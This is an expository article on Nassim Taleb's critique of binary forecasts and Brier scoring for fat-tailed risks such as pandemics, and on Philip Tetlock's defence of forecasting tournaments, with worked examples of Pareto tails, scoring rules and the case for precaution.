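# Taleb's critique of binary forecasting for fat-tailed risks and its bearing on AI forecasting

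## What the dispute is about and how it unfolded

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes on probability and risk, argues that a good record at yes-or-no forecasting is poor evidence that someone understands risks whose size varies enormously. A forecaster may correctly judge how likely a war is and have no idea whether it will kill a thousand people or fifty million. Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist known for the forecasting tournaments that Taleb attacks, replies that he never meant them to measure extreme risks. He adds that anyone who decides which dangers deserve precaution already relies on probabilities, stated or not. The dispute developed over finance, geopolitics and pandemics. It bears on AI because forecasts of AI catastrophe often take the form Taleb objects to, a single percentage for an event such as human extinction by a certain year.

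### Probability and payoff

*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) starts with a story from Taleb's earlier book *Fooled by Randomness*. A manager asks a trader whether the market will go up or down, and the trader confidently answers that it will go up. The manager then looks at the firm's positions, discovers that the trader has bet on a fall, and gets angry.

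A trader can think the market will probably rise and still bet on a fall, because the fall could be much larger. Suppose the market has a 90% chance of rising by 1% and a 10% chance of falling by 20%. The expected change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1%, so betting on a fall makes money on average. Over ten typical rounds, the trader loses 1 point nine times and gains 20 points once, finishing 11 points ahead. If the bets were scored only on whether the market fell, the trader would have one success in ten.

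The manager had asked for a binary forecast, a judgment about whether an event will happen, which a careful forecaster states as a probability. But the firm's income depended on the payoff, the gain or harm from each outcome, which varied with how far the market moved. Taleb applies the same distinction to other matters. He treats an election or a single patient's survival over a fixed period as binary, while war deaths, company sales and the severity of a recession can take a great many values.

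A forecaster can handle such a quantity in several ways. A point forecast is a single predicted number, such as "40,000 deaths". An exceedance probability is the probability that the quantity ends above a stated threshold, such as a 5% chance of more than a million deaths. Taleb also calls this the survival function, though strictly that term refers to the whole curve, which gives a probability for every threshold. An exceedance probability is itself a binary forecast, since the total either passes a million or does not, so the dispute covers forecasts of quantities like death tolls as well as events like elections and coin flips.

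### Scoring binary forecasts

The usual measure of a binary forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(f_t - o_t)^2$$

Here $f_t$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event $t$, and $o_t$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 80% to something that happened and 30% to something that did not scores (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065. Zero is perfect, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Some publications also add the squared gap for the event *not* happening, which doubles all these figures.)

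The logarithmic score uses the probability $p$ that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

$$S = -\ln p$$

With this sign, a lower score is again better. If an event occurs, the logarithmic penalty is 0.22 after a forecast of 80%, 4.6 after a forecast of 1%, and 9.2 after a forecast of 0.01%. The Brier penalties for the last two forecasts are nearly the same, at 0.9801 and 0.9998.

Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. But the rules penalize errors about rare events differently. If an event has a true probability of 1% and a forecaster puts it at 0.01%, a hundred times too low, the expected Brier score worsens by about 0.0001, which is too small to detect in any real tournament. The expected logarithmic score worsens from 0.056 to 0.092. Neither rule accounts for how large the event was.

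### Fat tails

How much that omission matters depends on the quantity. If the tallest person alive joins a sample of a thousand adults, the average height barely moves. With deaths in wars or pandemics, one event can outweigh everything else in the record. Statisticians call a quantity fat-tailed when its rare extreme values account for much of its average or total. The standard model is the Pareto distribution:

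$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{L}{x}\right)^{\alpha} \quad \text{for } x \geq L$$

$L$ is the smallest value the rule covers. The exponent $\alpha$, called the tail index, determines how fast the probability of larger events falls. Each tenfold increase in size divides the probability by $10^{\alpha}$, so a lower index means a fatter tail. Suppose $L$ is 1,000 deaths, so the rule describes only outbreaks that have already killed at least that many people.

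| Tail index | Chance of more than 10,000 deaths | Chance of more than 1 million deaths | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1,500 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 2,000 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 2,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 32 | infinite |

The average is $\alpha L/(\alpha - 1)$ when $\alpha$ is above 1. At 1 or below, the mathematical average is infinite. Taleb grants that casualty counts have a ceiling, since no pandemic can kill more people than exist, but he treats them as open-ended because the ceiling is so remote. In practice, when $\alpha$ is very low, the average of any historical record depends mostly on its largest event.

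By Taleb's figures, the level that a bell-curve quantity exceeds one time in ten thousand is about three times as far from the average as the level it exceeds one time in ten. For a Pareto quantity with an index of 1.1, the first level is more than 500 times as large as the second.

### The IARPA tournaments

The forecasting record that Taleb disputes comes mainly from a programme run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA wanted better forecasts from intelligence analysts, who mostly worked alone or in small groups and expressed their judgments in words. *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* (Matheny, 2010) presented the plan to prospective bidders. Teams would gather judgments from many people, combine them mathematically, and try to beat the plain average of those judgments by 20% in the first year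 and 65% by the fourth.

Matheny's plan was in one respect closer to Taleb's concerns than the tournaments' later reputation suggests, because it called for methods of forecasting the magnitude of events as well as their occurrence, and set a separate error measure for continuous quantities. But when the competition began in 2011, the official metric was the Brier score, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). Five research programmes competed on more than 200 questions in the first two years, on topics ranging from the price of Brent crude oil to clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. All the groups answered the same questions, with horizons of a few weeks to several months, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021).

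Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won the forecasting tournament. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) analyses more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of the project's participants made on 199 events over two years, and finds that the same people tended to stay accurate. Each year the project moved its top 2% into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Their accuracy did not fall back towards the average the following year, as would be expected if they had only been lucky. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues write that the project's best methods for combining forecasts beat the simple average of a control group by 60% and the rival teams by 40%.

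The choice of tournament questions matters most to the dispute. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that IARPA wanted questions that would resolve soon, so that forecasters got quick feedback, and that were neither hopelessly hard nor trivially easy. Experts therefore selected events that they judged in advance to be 10% to 90% likely. Their example of a question too easy to be worth asking is whether more than 100 million people will die in a nuclear war tomorrow, which virtually everyone would get right. Leaving out such questions is sensible in a test of individual skill, but it also means that the tournaments excluded, by design, the improbable but enormously harmful events that interest Taleb.

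### From a joint draft to a public break

Taleb initially praised Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) in *The Black Swan* (2007), his own book on rare events of huge consequence. Tetlock had collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that they were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers note, with some irritation, that this study also used Brier scores.

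In June 2013 Taleb and Tetlock drafted *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, which borrows two terms from option traders. "Binaries" are predictions or bets with a yes-or-no payoff, and "vanilla" exposures are those whose payoff varies with the size of the outcome. The draft's opening, which Hedge Fund Alpha reprints as *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, gives examples. Five hundred people cannot win a presidential election, but a company that someone correctly predicts will be "profitable" may earn one dollar or ten billion. Before 1914, a few observers saw that the great powers of Europe might go to war, but almost nobody foresaw that the war would kill some twenty million people.

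The former co-authors now disagree about what this draft meant. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers say that it recognised the two research programmes as complementary. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, say that it claimed "the exact opposite" for fat-tailed quantities, and that this is why Taleb refused to take part in the IARPA exercise. The draft's abstract favours Taleb's reading, since it warns that hedging vanilla exposures with binary bets "can be disastrous". But in *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, a solo working paper that reuses passages from the draft, Taleb concedes that people can become "pretty good" at binary predictions, at least over short periods and with rapid feedback. He adds that efforts to improve at this task may leave people oblivious to catastrophic exposure. In this period, then, Taleb accepted that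 superforecasters' skill could exist but denied that it carried over to fat-tailed quantities.

In 2015 Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner published *Superforecasting*, which brought the tournament results to a wide audience. Tetlock says Taleb's attacks began that year. In tweets collected on Taleb's website, Tetlock gives more than one reason for the break. On 7 April 2020 he attributed it to the question in their joint paper, whether anyone can set priorities without assigning probabilities to tail risks. Eleven days later he blamed Taleb's conduct on Twitter. The exchanges became personal, with Taleb calling Tetlock a "rat" and Tetlock comparing Taleb to Churchill's fanatic, who can't change his mind and won't change the subject. In an April 2019 tweet, Tetlock had invited Taleb to publish a serious critique in a good journal and promised to respond.

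### Two papers and the pandemic

Taleb published two critiques in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, and readers often treat them as one. *On the statistical differences between binary forecasts and real-world payoffs* (2020), which contains the trader story, makes the full case against binary forecasts. Taleb had presented a version of it at a forecasting conference in New York in October 2018, before Tetlock's invitation. The paper criticizes the Brier score, prediction markets and psychologists who conclude that people overestimate rare dangers, and it proves that an event's probability and its expected harm can diverge.

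The other paper is about COVID-19. In March 2020 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis wrote in the medical news outlet *STAT* that governments were making decisions about the virus without reliable data. Meanwhile, research groups were publishing single-number predictions of its toll, many of which turned out badly wrong. In June Ioannidis and two colleagues declared in an essay that forecasting for COVID-19 had failed. Taleb (2020) replied in a short commentary on the website of the International Institute of Forecasters. That summer Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) published a longer version, *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*.

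They argued that the forecasters and the critics had made the same mistake of treating a point forecast as the test of whether science understood the pandemic. Earlier work by Cirillo and Taleb on 72 historical pandemics had estimated a tail index below 1, and the three authors argue that such a quantity has no stable average to predict. Researchers can still learn the shape of the tail, which the three thought alarming enough to justify early action, such as quarantines for travellers, without waiting for better data on the virus. They added that more uncertainty strengthens the case for precaution, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill gets off the plane while that is still possible.

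The pandemic paper mentions superforecasting only in passing. It refers in one sentence to the superforecasting "masquerade", and in a footnote it criticizes the use of "sports-like" tournaments for tail risks instead of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates the largest events from data on large events. But these remarks provoked Tetlock. The journal published the paper in its 2022 volume, so later writers cite it as Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2022). Tetlock, Lu and Mellers set out to rebut this paper rather than the fuller one of 2020, which explains much of the confusion between the two. Taleb, Richman and colleagues replied in 2023. They referred readers to both papers for most of the argument and added a new result on how a small error in a probability can become an enormous error in the size of the corresponding event.

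## Taleb's argument: why the probability of an event is not its expected harm

Taleb objects to binary forecasts because most serious harms vary in size. He argues that the expected harm from large events can far exceed what their probability suggests, and that one can even rise while the other falls. He adds that binary forecasters' scores stabilize quickly even when the harm does not. Most of the mathematics is short and uncontroversial, but some of Taleb's conclusions go beyond it.

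### Harms without a typical size

Taleb objects to forecasts of a "collapse" or a "disaster" because these words cover events of very different sizes. He takes his example from a 2019 article by Dana, Atanasov, Tetlock and Mellers, which mentions a person who claims that "a climate disaster is imminent". Taleb compares a bet on such an event to health insurance that pays the same lump sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness.

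Knowing that a quantity exceeded a threshold doesn't tell us by how much. This matters little for quantities that follow a bell curve, because their extreme values cluster just beyond any high threshold. Values above four standard deviations, for example, average only about 4.2. A quantity that follows a Pareto distribution has no typical extreme, because values above any threshold average the same multiple of that threshold. If pandemic deaths follow this distribution and pandemics that kill more than a million people average three million deaths, those that kill more than ten million average thirty million.

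In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb contrasts two kinds of plane crash. An ordinary crash kills between 100 and 400 people, and it makes sense to try to make such crashes rarer. The other kind is a hypothetical crash that kills everyone who has ever flown. For that kind, he would stop counting events and try to limit the damage a single crash can do.

Harm can also grow faster than the size of the event that causes it. Taleb imagines a fund that earns $1 - x^2$ each day, where $x$ is that day's price movement in standard deviations. In one seven-day run, prices move by 1 on five days and by 0 on two, and the fund gains 2. In another run, prices stay still for six days and then move by 5, and the fund loses 18. The average movement is 0.71 both times, so a forecast that the average would stay below 1 is correct in both runs. Taleb uses the example to explain why XIV, an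 investment product tied to market volatility, collapsed in February 2018.

### The gap between the two quantities

Let $X$ be the size of an event, such as the number of deaths, let $f$ be its probability density, and let $K$ be a threshold. Taleb compares

$$I_1 = \int_K^\infty x f(x)\,dx \qquad \text{and} \qquad I_2 = K \cdot P(X > K)$$

$I_1$ is the expected harm from events above the threshold. $I_2$ is what remains if every such event does only as much harm as one exactly at the threshold. For a Pareto quantity with a tail index above 1, the ratio is

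$$\frac{I_1}{I_2} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1}$$

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills more than a million people. Multiplying the threshold by the probability gives 10,000 expected deaths, but the true figure is 15,000 if the tail index is 3 and 110,000 if it is 1.1. At 1.16, the index Taleb associates with the "80/20" pattern (a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land), the true figure is about 7 times the product of threshold and probability. In his table, this ratio is 11 at every threshold for a Pareto quantity with an index of 1.1. For a bell curve, it is 1.36 at a threshold exceeded one time in ten and 1.08 at one exceeded one time in a thousand, and it approaches 1 further out.

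Uncertainty about the index raises the average ratio, because the ratio climbs steeply as the index nears 1. If the index is equally likely to be 1.1 or 1.3, the ratio averages 7.7, compared with 6 at the midpoint of 1.2.

Taleb uses the ratio to defend ordinary people against psychologists who report that people overestimate how often rare dangers such as floods, tornadoes and botulism occur. Someone who treats a 1% risk as 11% may be allowing for severity. (The same adjustment turns 10% into 110%, which Taleb marks with a "sic".) He accepts that people overweight small probabilities in experiments where they see the odds and the prize is fixed, but denies that this carries over to real dangers. The calculation shows that apparent overestimates could be sensible, but Taleb ran no experiment to test whether the people in those studies were in fact weighing severity.

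The formula also shows a limit to Taleb's conclusion. For a given tail index, halving the probability halves the expected harm, so an accurate probability is useful to anyone who also knows the index. If the index is unknown, the same probability is consistent with expected harms that differ by up to a factor of ten.

### When the probability falls and the harm rises

Taleb's example of the two moving apart uses a lognormal quantity, one whose logarithm follows a bell curve. The parameter $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that logarithm, so it measures how uncertain the outcome is. Taleb raises $\sigma$ while holding the average, $m$, fixed. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, his formulas amount to

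$$P(X > m) = 1 - \Phi(\sigma/2), \qquad \int_m^\infty x f(x)\,dx = m\,\Phi(\sigma/2)$$

As $\sigma$ goes from 1 to 2, the chance of exceeding the average, $m$, falls from 31% to 16%, but the expected payoff from above-average outcomes rises from $0.69m$ to $0.84m$. The payoff rises because the mean size of these outcomes grows from $2.2m$ to $5.3m$. An analyst who tracked only the probability would report an improvement. Taleb sees the same pattern in venture capital, where riskier projects succeed less often but pay more when they do.

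This reversal depends on where the threshold lies. Taleb writes that for thresholds in the tail, the values of binary and open-ended bets "almost always" react in opposite ways to more uncertainty. His own lognormal example does not support this at a threshold of ten times the average, where the same increase in $\sigma$ raises both the probability, from 0.25% to 1.6%, and the expected payoff, from 0.04 to 0.44 of $m$. The probability begins to fall only once $\sigma$ passes about 2.1. For extreme events, a rising binary forecast can therefore be right about the direction of the risk but understate the increase in expected harm, which here grows twelvefold while the probability grows sixfold.

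### Scores that settle and averages that do not

The squared error on any one binary forecast lies between 0 and 1, so no single event can dominate a Brier score. Taleb shows that if forecasts are independent, the distribution of the score approaches a bell curve as they accumulate, whether the questions concern coin flips or wars. A running total of actual losses has the same fat tail as the individual losses. A forecaster can therefore earn a convincing score over a period too short to include the event that dominates total losses.

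Halving the error in an average takes four times as much data for a bell-curve quantity, but for a Pareto quantity with an index of 1.13 it eventually takes more than 400 times as much. In the pandemic paper, Taleb and colleagues estimate that matching the reliability of 30 bell-curve observations would take $10^{14}$ (a hundred trillion) observations.

That number is uncertain. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) gives more than $10^9$ additional observations for nearly the same index, and *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives $10^{11}$. The 2018 paper includes a shortcut that extrapolates from how much a second observation improves on one alone, but a table in the same paper shows that the rate of improvement rises as samples grow. Using only the long-run rate gives about three million observations, which is probably too low because improvement is slower at first. Even three million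 is far more than the 72 pandemics in Cirillo and Taleb's historical record.

Taleb and his co-authors call variables with an index of 1 or below, which have no finite average, "simply not forecastable". As a rule of thumb, they extend this to any index up to 2.5, because the average would take too long to stabilise. Cirillo, one of the co-authors, repeats both limits in his part of *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field. But the proof covers only forecasts of the average. A Pareto quantity has a median whatever its index. For example, if outbreaks start at 1,000 deaths and the index is 0.5, half of them kill fewer than 4,000 people. A forecaster can correctly predict that median while knowing little about the total harm.

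This is also why Taleb and his two co-authors reject point forecasts as a test of understanding. In one of their illustrations, 85% of outcomes fall below the average and half fall below 13% of it, so a forecaster who gave the exact average would usually seem to have exaggerated. Small errors in an outbreak's estimated growth rate make prediction harder still. Over 60 days, continuous growth at 10% a day multiplies cases about 400 times, while growth at 12% a day multiplies them more than 1,300 times. If the total growth over a period follows an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed, the number of cases follows a Pareto distribution, which is fat-tailed. A forecast may also change what people do. Taleb and his co-authors interpreted Anthony Fauci's June 2020 warning that US infections could reach 100,000 a day as a statement of what might happen without action, not as a prediction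 to be marked right or wrong.

They would study the shape of the tail and the largest values it can produce. They point out that the Dutch build dykes for extreme sea levels, including levels worse than any on record, and not for the average. A tally of past floods gives zero probability to anything higher than the previous worst, whereas an estimate of the tail index extrapolates beyond it. The index can also be fairly stable when averages are not. Nine random selections of 30 pandemics from the 72 gave similar values for it. For quantities with an index above 1, Taleb recommends estimating the index first and calculating the average from it. This works better than averaging the data directly, but the result is still sensitive to small changes in the index near 1, where lowering it from 1.1 to 1.05 raises the ratio of expected harm to threshold times probability from 11 to 21.

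### Asking about several thresholds

Taleb's comparison involves a single threshold, and forecasters can give probabilities for more than one. In their 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues themselves write the expected harm as

$$\int_K^\infty x f(x)\,dx = K \cdot P(X > K) + \int_K^\infty P(X > x)\,dx$$

They use this equation to show that the last term "can dominate" when tails are fat. But that term consists entirely of exceedance probabilities, each of which is a binary forecast. A forecaster who gave the probability for every threshold above $K$ would therefore also have given the expected harm.

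Probabilities for only a few thresholds give a range for the expected harm. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for deaths from pandemics over the next decade: 10% for more than 1 million, 1% for more than 10 million, 0.1% for more than 100 million and 0.01% for more than 1 billion. The first forecast implies at least 1 million × 10% = 100,000 expected deaths. The second adds at least 9 million × 1% = 90,000, because any toll above 10 million includes at least 9 million deaths beyond the first million. The other two add at least 90,000 each, so the minimum is 370,000. The range has no maximum, because the forecasts don't limit how far the toll could exceed 1 billion.

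Taleb replies that reproducing an open-ended payoff takes an infinite series of binary bets, and that a prediction market offering them all would have become a financial market. He allows that binary bets can reproduce a payoff with three possible values, and the same method works for any finite number of values. His objection therefore applies fully only where the harm has no upper limit.

In practice, errors in the probabilities at the highest thresholds can greatly change the estimate of expected harm, and they are hard to detect. If the chance of more than a billion deaths is really 0.05% and not 0.01%, the minimum expected death toll in the example nearly doubles, to 730,000. The same error worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score on that question by less than 0.000001. Tetlock and colleagues accept that tail risks call for full distributions and other scoring rules, such as the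 logarithmic score.

Better scoring rules help only up to a point. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019), Brehmer and Strokorb, who took no part in the dispute, proved that even when forecasters report an entire distribution, no proper scoring rule can reliably separate forecasts by their ultimate tail behaviour. Suppose an event's size follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 3, except for a one-in-a-million chance that it follows one with an index of 0.5. That small chance makes the true average infinite. A forecaster who leaves it out gets the tail wrong but expects almost the same score as one who includes it, and the difference becomes arbitrarily small as the chance shrinks. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which evaluates machine-learning forecasts of whole distributions, adds that testing predictions of rare events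 can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

The proof weakens both the case for asking about many thresholds and Taleb's alternative. No score can elicit the tail index, so a tournament could not reward people for estimating it correctly. But the proof concerns behaviour as sizes grow without limit. Over any finite set of thresholds, a proper score still favours the right probabilities, given enough events.

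### What a ceiling changes

Death tolls cannot exceed the world's population. Whether Taleb can reasonably ignore that limit depends on how far it is from the threshold. In the pandemic example, the four binary forecasts imply at least 370,000 expected deaths, and capping the toll at 8 billion gives a maximum of 3.5 million, which still leaves a wide range.

With a ceiling $C$, the ratio of expected harm to threshold times probability becomes

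$$1 + \int_1^{C/K} u^{-\alpha}\,du$$

The figures below are new calculations from this formula and do not come from Taleb or Tetlock. They are based on the assumption that a Pareto curve holds even for the largest events, and any death toll above the ceiling is counted as the death of everyone.

| Tail index | No ceiling | Threshold of 1 million deaths, ceiling of 8 billion | Threshold of 10% of humanity, ceiling of everyone |
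|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 1 | infinite | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | infinite | 178 | 5.3 |

For a threshold of a million deaths, Taleb's approximation barely weakens his practical argument. At a tail index of 0.5, which is consistent with Cirillo and Taleb's estimate for pandemics, the expected harm is finite but still 178 times the threshold multiplied by the probability of exceeding it.

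When the threshold is 10% of humanity, the maximum death toll is only ten times the threshold, so the ratio cannot exceed 10, whatever the shape of the tail. Even a ratio of 5.3 requires an extreme assumption, because a tail index of 0.5 means that nearly a third of the catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity kill everyone. A three- to fivefold gap is large enough to affect decisions, but a forecaster could close much of it by answering two or three more questions about higher death tolls.

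For literal extinction, measured in deaths, the ratio is 1. Taleb accepts binary forecasts where the payoff is binary, and his paper's condition for this is that the harm must be the same for every outcome above the threshold. Extinction meets that condition, though he does not include it in his list of such cases.

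## Tetlock's reply and Taleb's rejoinder

In their 2022 reply to the pandemic paper, Tetlock and colleagues defend the tournaments and challenge Taleb's case for precaution, but they concede a good deal about rare events. In their short 2023 rejoinder, Taleb and colleagues mostly dispute whether better probabilities are worth having, not whether superforecasters produce them.

### What the tournaments were for

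Tetlock and colleagues reply that estimating the risk of extreme events "never was the goal" of the tournaments. IARPA instead asked more than 400 near-term questions over four years. On those questions, the Good Judgment Project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, the rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

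A forecaster who always gives 70% to the correct answer has a Brier score of 0.09. Lowering that score by 25% would require giving the correct answer 74%, and lowering it by 70% would require giving it 84%. In an undated set of slides, *How much better can we get*, Tetlock reports that superforecaster teams predicted events 400 days ahead as accurately as regular forecasters predicted them 150 days ahead.

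Tetlock and colleagues compare Taleb to someone who dismisses a 30% improvement in human eyesight because people still can't spot predators miles away. They add that near-term forecasts may help with larger dangers. A small event such as a naval skirmish in the South China Sea could be an early warning of a war between China and the United States, which they say could kill 600 million people. This is the main way that skill in forecasting tournaments might help with the risks that worry Taleb. They present it as a possibility and describe no case in which tournament forecasts of small events gave warning of a large one.

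### Hits and false alarms

Tetlock and colleagues try to reconcile the two programmes through signal detection theory, which measures how well an observer separates signals from noise. The hit rate is the share of events for which the observer raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-events for which the observer raises one. Anyone can catch more events by raising the alarm more readily, but a skilled observer raises fewer false alarms at the same hit rate.

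In the standard model, the observer's evidence follows one bell curve when an event is coming and a lower one when it is not. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, measures skill. Tetlock and colleagues put it at roughly 1.0 for superforecasters and 0.5 for regular forecasters, which gives these trade-offs:

| Real events caught | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, regular forecasters |
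|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Tetlock and colleagues argue that forecasters can improve the trade-off between missed events and false alarms, while policymakers choose a point on it. On their account, Taleb wants policymakers to tolerate many false alarms where the danger is systemic, and better forecasters would reduce the number they have to tolerate. Tetlock and colleagues therefore call the programmes complementary and say that the 2013 draft recognised this, which Taleb and colleagues deny.

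How often an alarm is right also depends on how common the event is, so the table does not show it. The following figures are new calculations from the same model, for forecasters who catch half of the real threats. If 30% of the threats under review are real, superforecasters are right in 57% of their alarms and regular forecasters in 41%. If only 1 threat in 1,000 is real, superforecasters are right in about 0.3% of their alarms. They raise about 320 false alarms for every correct one, and regular forecasters raise about 620. A stricter standard for raising an alarm doesn't solve the problem, because superforecasters would have to miss 92% of the real events to be right in even 1% of their alarms.

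Halving false alarms would still be useful, and an alarm that is right 0.3% of the time is worth acting on if the response costs less than about 1/320 of the harm it prevents. But these figures depend on superforecasters being as skilled at forecasting one-in-1,000 events as they are on the questions used to estimate their skill, which had probabilities of 10% to 90%.

Taleb and colleagues reject the framework in one sentence, saying that the language of false positives suits medicine but is not useful in risk and insurance. The pandemic paper argues more fully that the search for an optimal alarm system is meaningless when the tail index is 2 or below, because the variance is then infinite and the usual estimates, including those of correct and false alarms, are misleading. This seems too strong for an alarm about a yes-or-no event, because a false-alarm rate is a proportion, and Taleb's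 own argument implies that estimates of proportions converge quickly. Estimates of the harm from a miss may never converge, and the trade-off curve leaves that harm out, so a missed skirmish counts the same as a missed world war. Policymakers need to estimate the harm to choose their point on the curve, so Tetlock's division of labour leaves them with the part of the problem that fat tails make hardest.

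Weather forecasters face a milder version of this problem. A verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, notes that deliberately overforecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, may be justified when a miss is costly. Doing so, however, leads to much worse squared-error scores. Under Tetlock's division of labour, forecasters don't need to exaggerate. If a missed fog costs fifty times as much as a false alarm, the airport can act on any honest forecast of 2% or more.

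### Whether precaution needs probabilities

No society can take precautions against everything, so someone has to decide which threats are too improbable to act on. Tetlock and colleagues argue that otherwise anyone with a worst-case story gains a veto over new technology. Their examples are genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. On Twitter in May 2020, Tetlock warned that "clever rent-seekers" could invent tail risks to block innovation. He proposed that both sides in such a dispute make short-term forecasts on the key issues and stake their credibility on the results.

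Taleb and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They accept that some risk claims are frivolous, and they limit precaution to systemic risks that spread by multiplication and have fat tails. Ioannidis and his co-authors had compared a younger person's daily risk of dying from COVID-19 to the risk of dying on a drive to work. Taleb and colleagues reply that car accidents aren't contagious, whereas each infection can cause more, so a low risk to one person is a poor guide to the possible total. When a risk of this kind threatens survival, they demand "evidence of no harm" rather than just an absence of evidence of harm.

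The restriction does screen out many dangers, including traffic accidents, without anyone estimating a probability. But it sorts threats by how they spread, not by how likely they are. One fear about particle accelerators was that a collision might produce a strange form of matter that converts everything it touches. Such a process would be systemic and multiplicative, so the restriction would not screen it out, however improbable it is.

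Evidence of no harm rarely reduces a risk to zero, so the screening also requires someone to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough. For example, a thousand independent trials without an accident are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a 0.3% chance of an accident in each trial. Tetlock is therefore right that precaution rests on probabilities.

Deciding whether to take a precaution often requires only a rough probability estimate. If a precaution costs a ten-thousandth of the harm it would prevent, it is worth taking at any probability above 0.01%, so the decision is the same whether the true figure is 0.1% or 5%. This supports Taleb's advice to act early, while measures are cheap. For expensive measures, such as banning a technology, the estimate matters much more, and it is unclear who could supply a reliable one.

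### How far the skill extends

Tetlock and colleagues do not claim that superforecasters can predict tail events, and they write that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to "fall toward zero" as events become rarer. Tetlock had made the same point in March 2020, using Taleb's metaphor of the black swan: "The grayer the swan, the scarcer the superforecasters." Nobody had tested the methods on tail risks, and Tetlock and colleagues say neither side knows how rare events must be before the methods stop helping.

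The question is hard to settle because the events are rare. If 1,000 independent events each have a one-in-1,000 chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. If none does, a forecaster who gave each event a probability of 0.01% would score better than one who gave the correct probability of 0.1%.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, go further and call tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing forecasts of existential risk that people can act on. Feedback comes slowly, and short-term indicators of long-run outcomes are hard to find. They propose supplementing accuracy scores with measures that draw on other people's judgments. Tetlock and colleagues had also announced tests of superforecasters and specialists on such risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the first results, including forecasts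 about AI, in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

Besides the logarithmic score, Tetlock and colleagues suggest an extremal dependence index for rare events. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, address the problem that traditional measures of yes-or-no forecasts shrink to trivial values as events become rarer. With $H$ for the hit rate and $F$ for the false-alarm rate, the basic index is

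$$\text{EDI} = \frac{\ln F - \ln H}{\ln F + \ln H}$$

It is 0 for an observer who does no better than chance. If they caught half of the events, the superforecasters in the table above would score 0.45 and the regular forecasters 0.26. Meteorologists have used a symmetric version to check rainfall forecasts, according to ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre.

The index does not depend on how common the event is, so it can be used to compare forecasts of common and rare events. For the same reason, the superforecasters' score of 0.45 applies whether 57% or 0.3% of their alarms are right. The index also requires someone to turn each probability into an alarm or no alarm. It may help show whether skill persists as events become rarer, but it does not answer Taleb's objection about size because it ignores how large each event was.

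### Small errors in a probability

The new result in the rejoinder concerns errors in the probability. A tournament typically fixes a threshold, such as 10 million deaths, and asks for the probability of exceeding it. Banks and flood engineers often do the reverse: they fix a probability, such as 1%, and ask what loss or water level has that chance of being exceeded. For a Pareto quantity, the answer is

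$$K = L \cdot P^{-1/\alpha}$$

Suppose outbreaks start at 1,000 deaths and the tail index is 0.5. An outbreak then has a 1% chance of exceeding 10 million deaths, a 0.5% chance of exceeding 40 million and a 0.1% chance of exceeding 1 billion. An error of less than one percentage point in the probability can therefore move the threshold by hundreds of millions of deaths.

Taleb and colleagues treat the probability as uncertain and give it a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. They prove that the corresponding threshold has a finite average only if $\alpha > 1/a$. A low $a$ puts more weight on probabilities near zero, where the threshold becomes very large. They conclude that even when the error in the probability is small, the error in the size of the event "can be infinite".

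How much this matters depends on how precise the probability estimate is. With an average estimate of 1% and a tail index of 0.5, as before, setting $a$ to 1 and $b$ to 99 gives the probability a standard deviation of about one percentage point, and the average threshold is infinite. If $a$ is 10 and $b$ is 990, the standard deviation is 0.3 points and the average threshold is about 14 million deaths, compared with 10 million when the probability is known to be exactly 1%. The error is infinite in the first case because the forecaster can't rule out probabilities close to zero, which is a realistic problem for rare events but not an inevitable one. The error is also in the threshold calculated for a fixed probability, whereas most tournament questions fix the threshold and ask for the probability.

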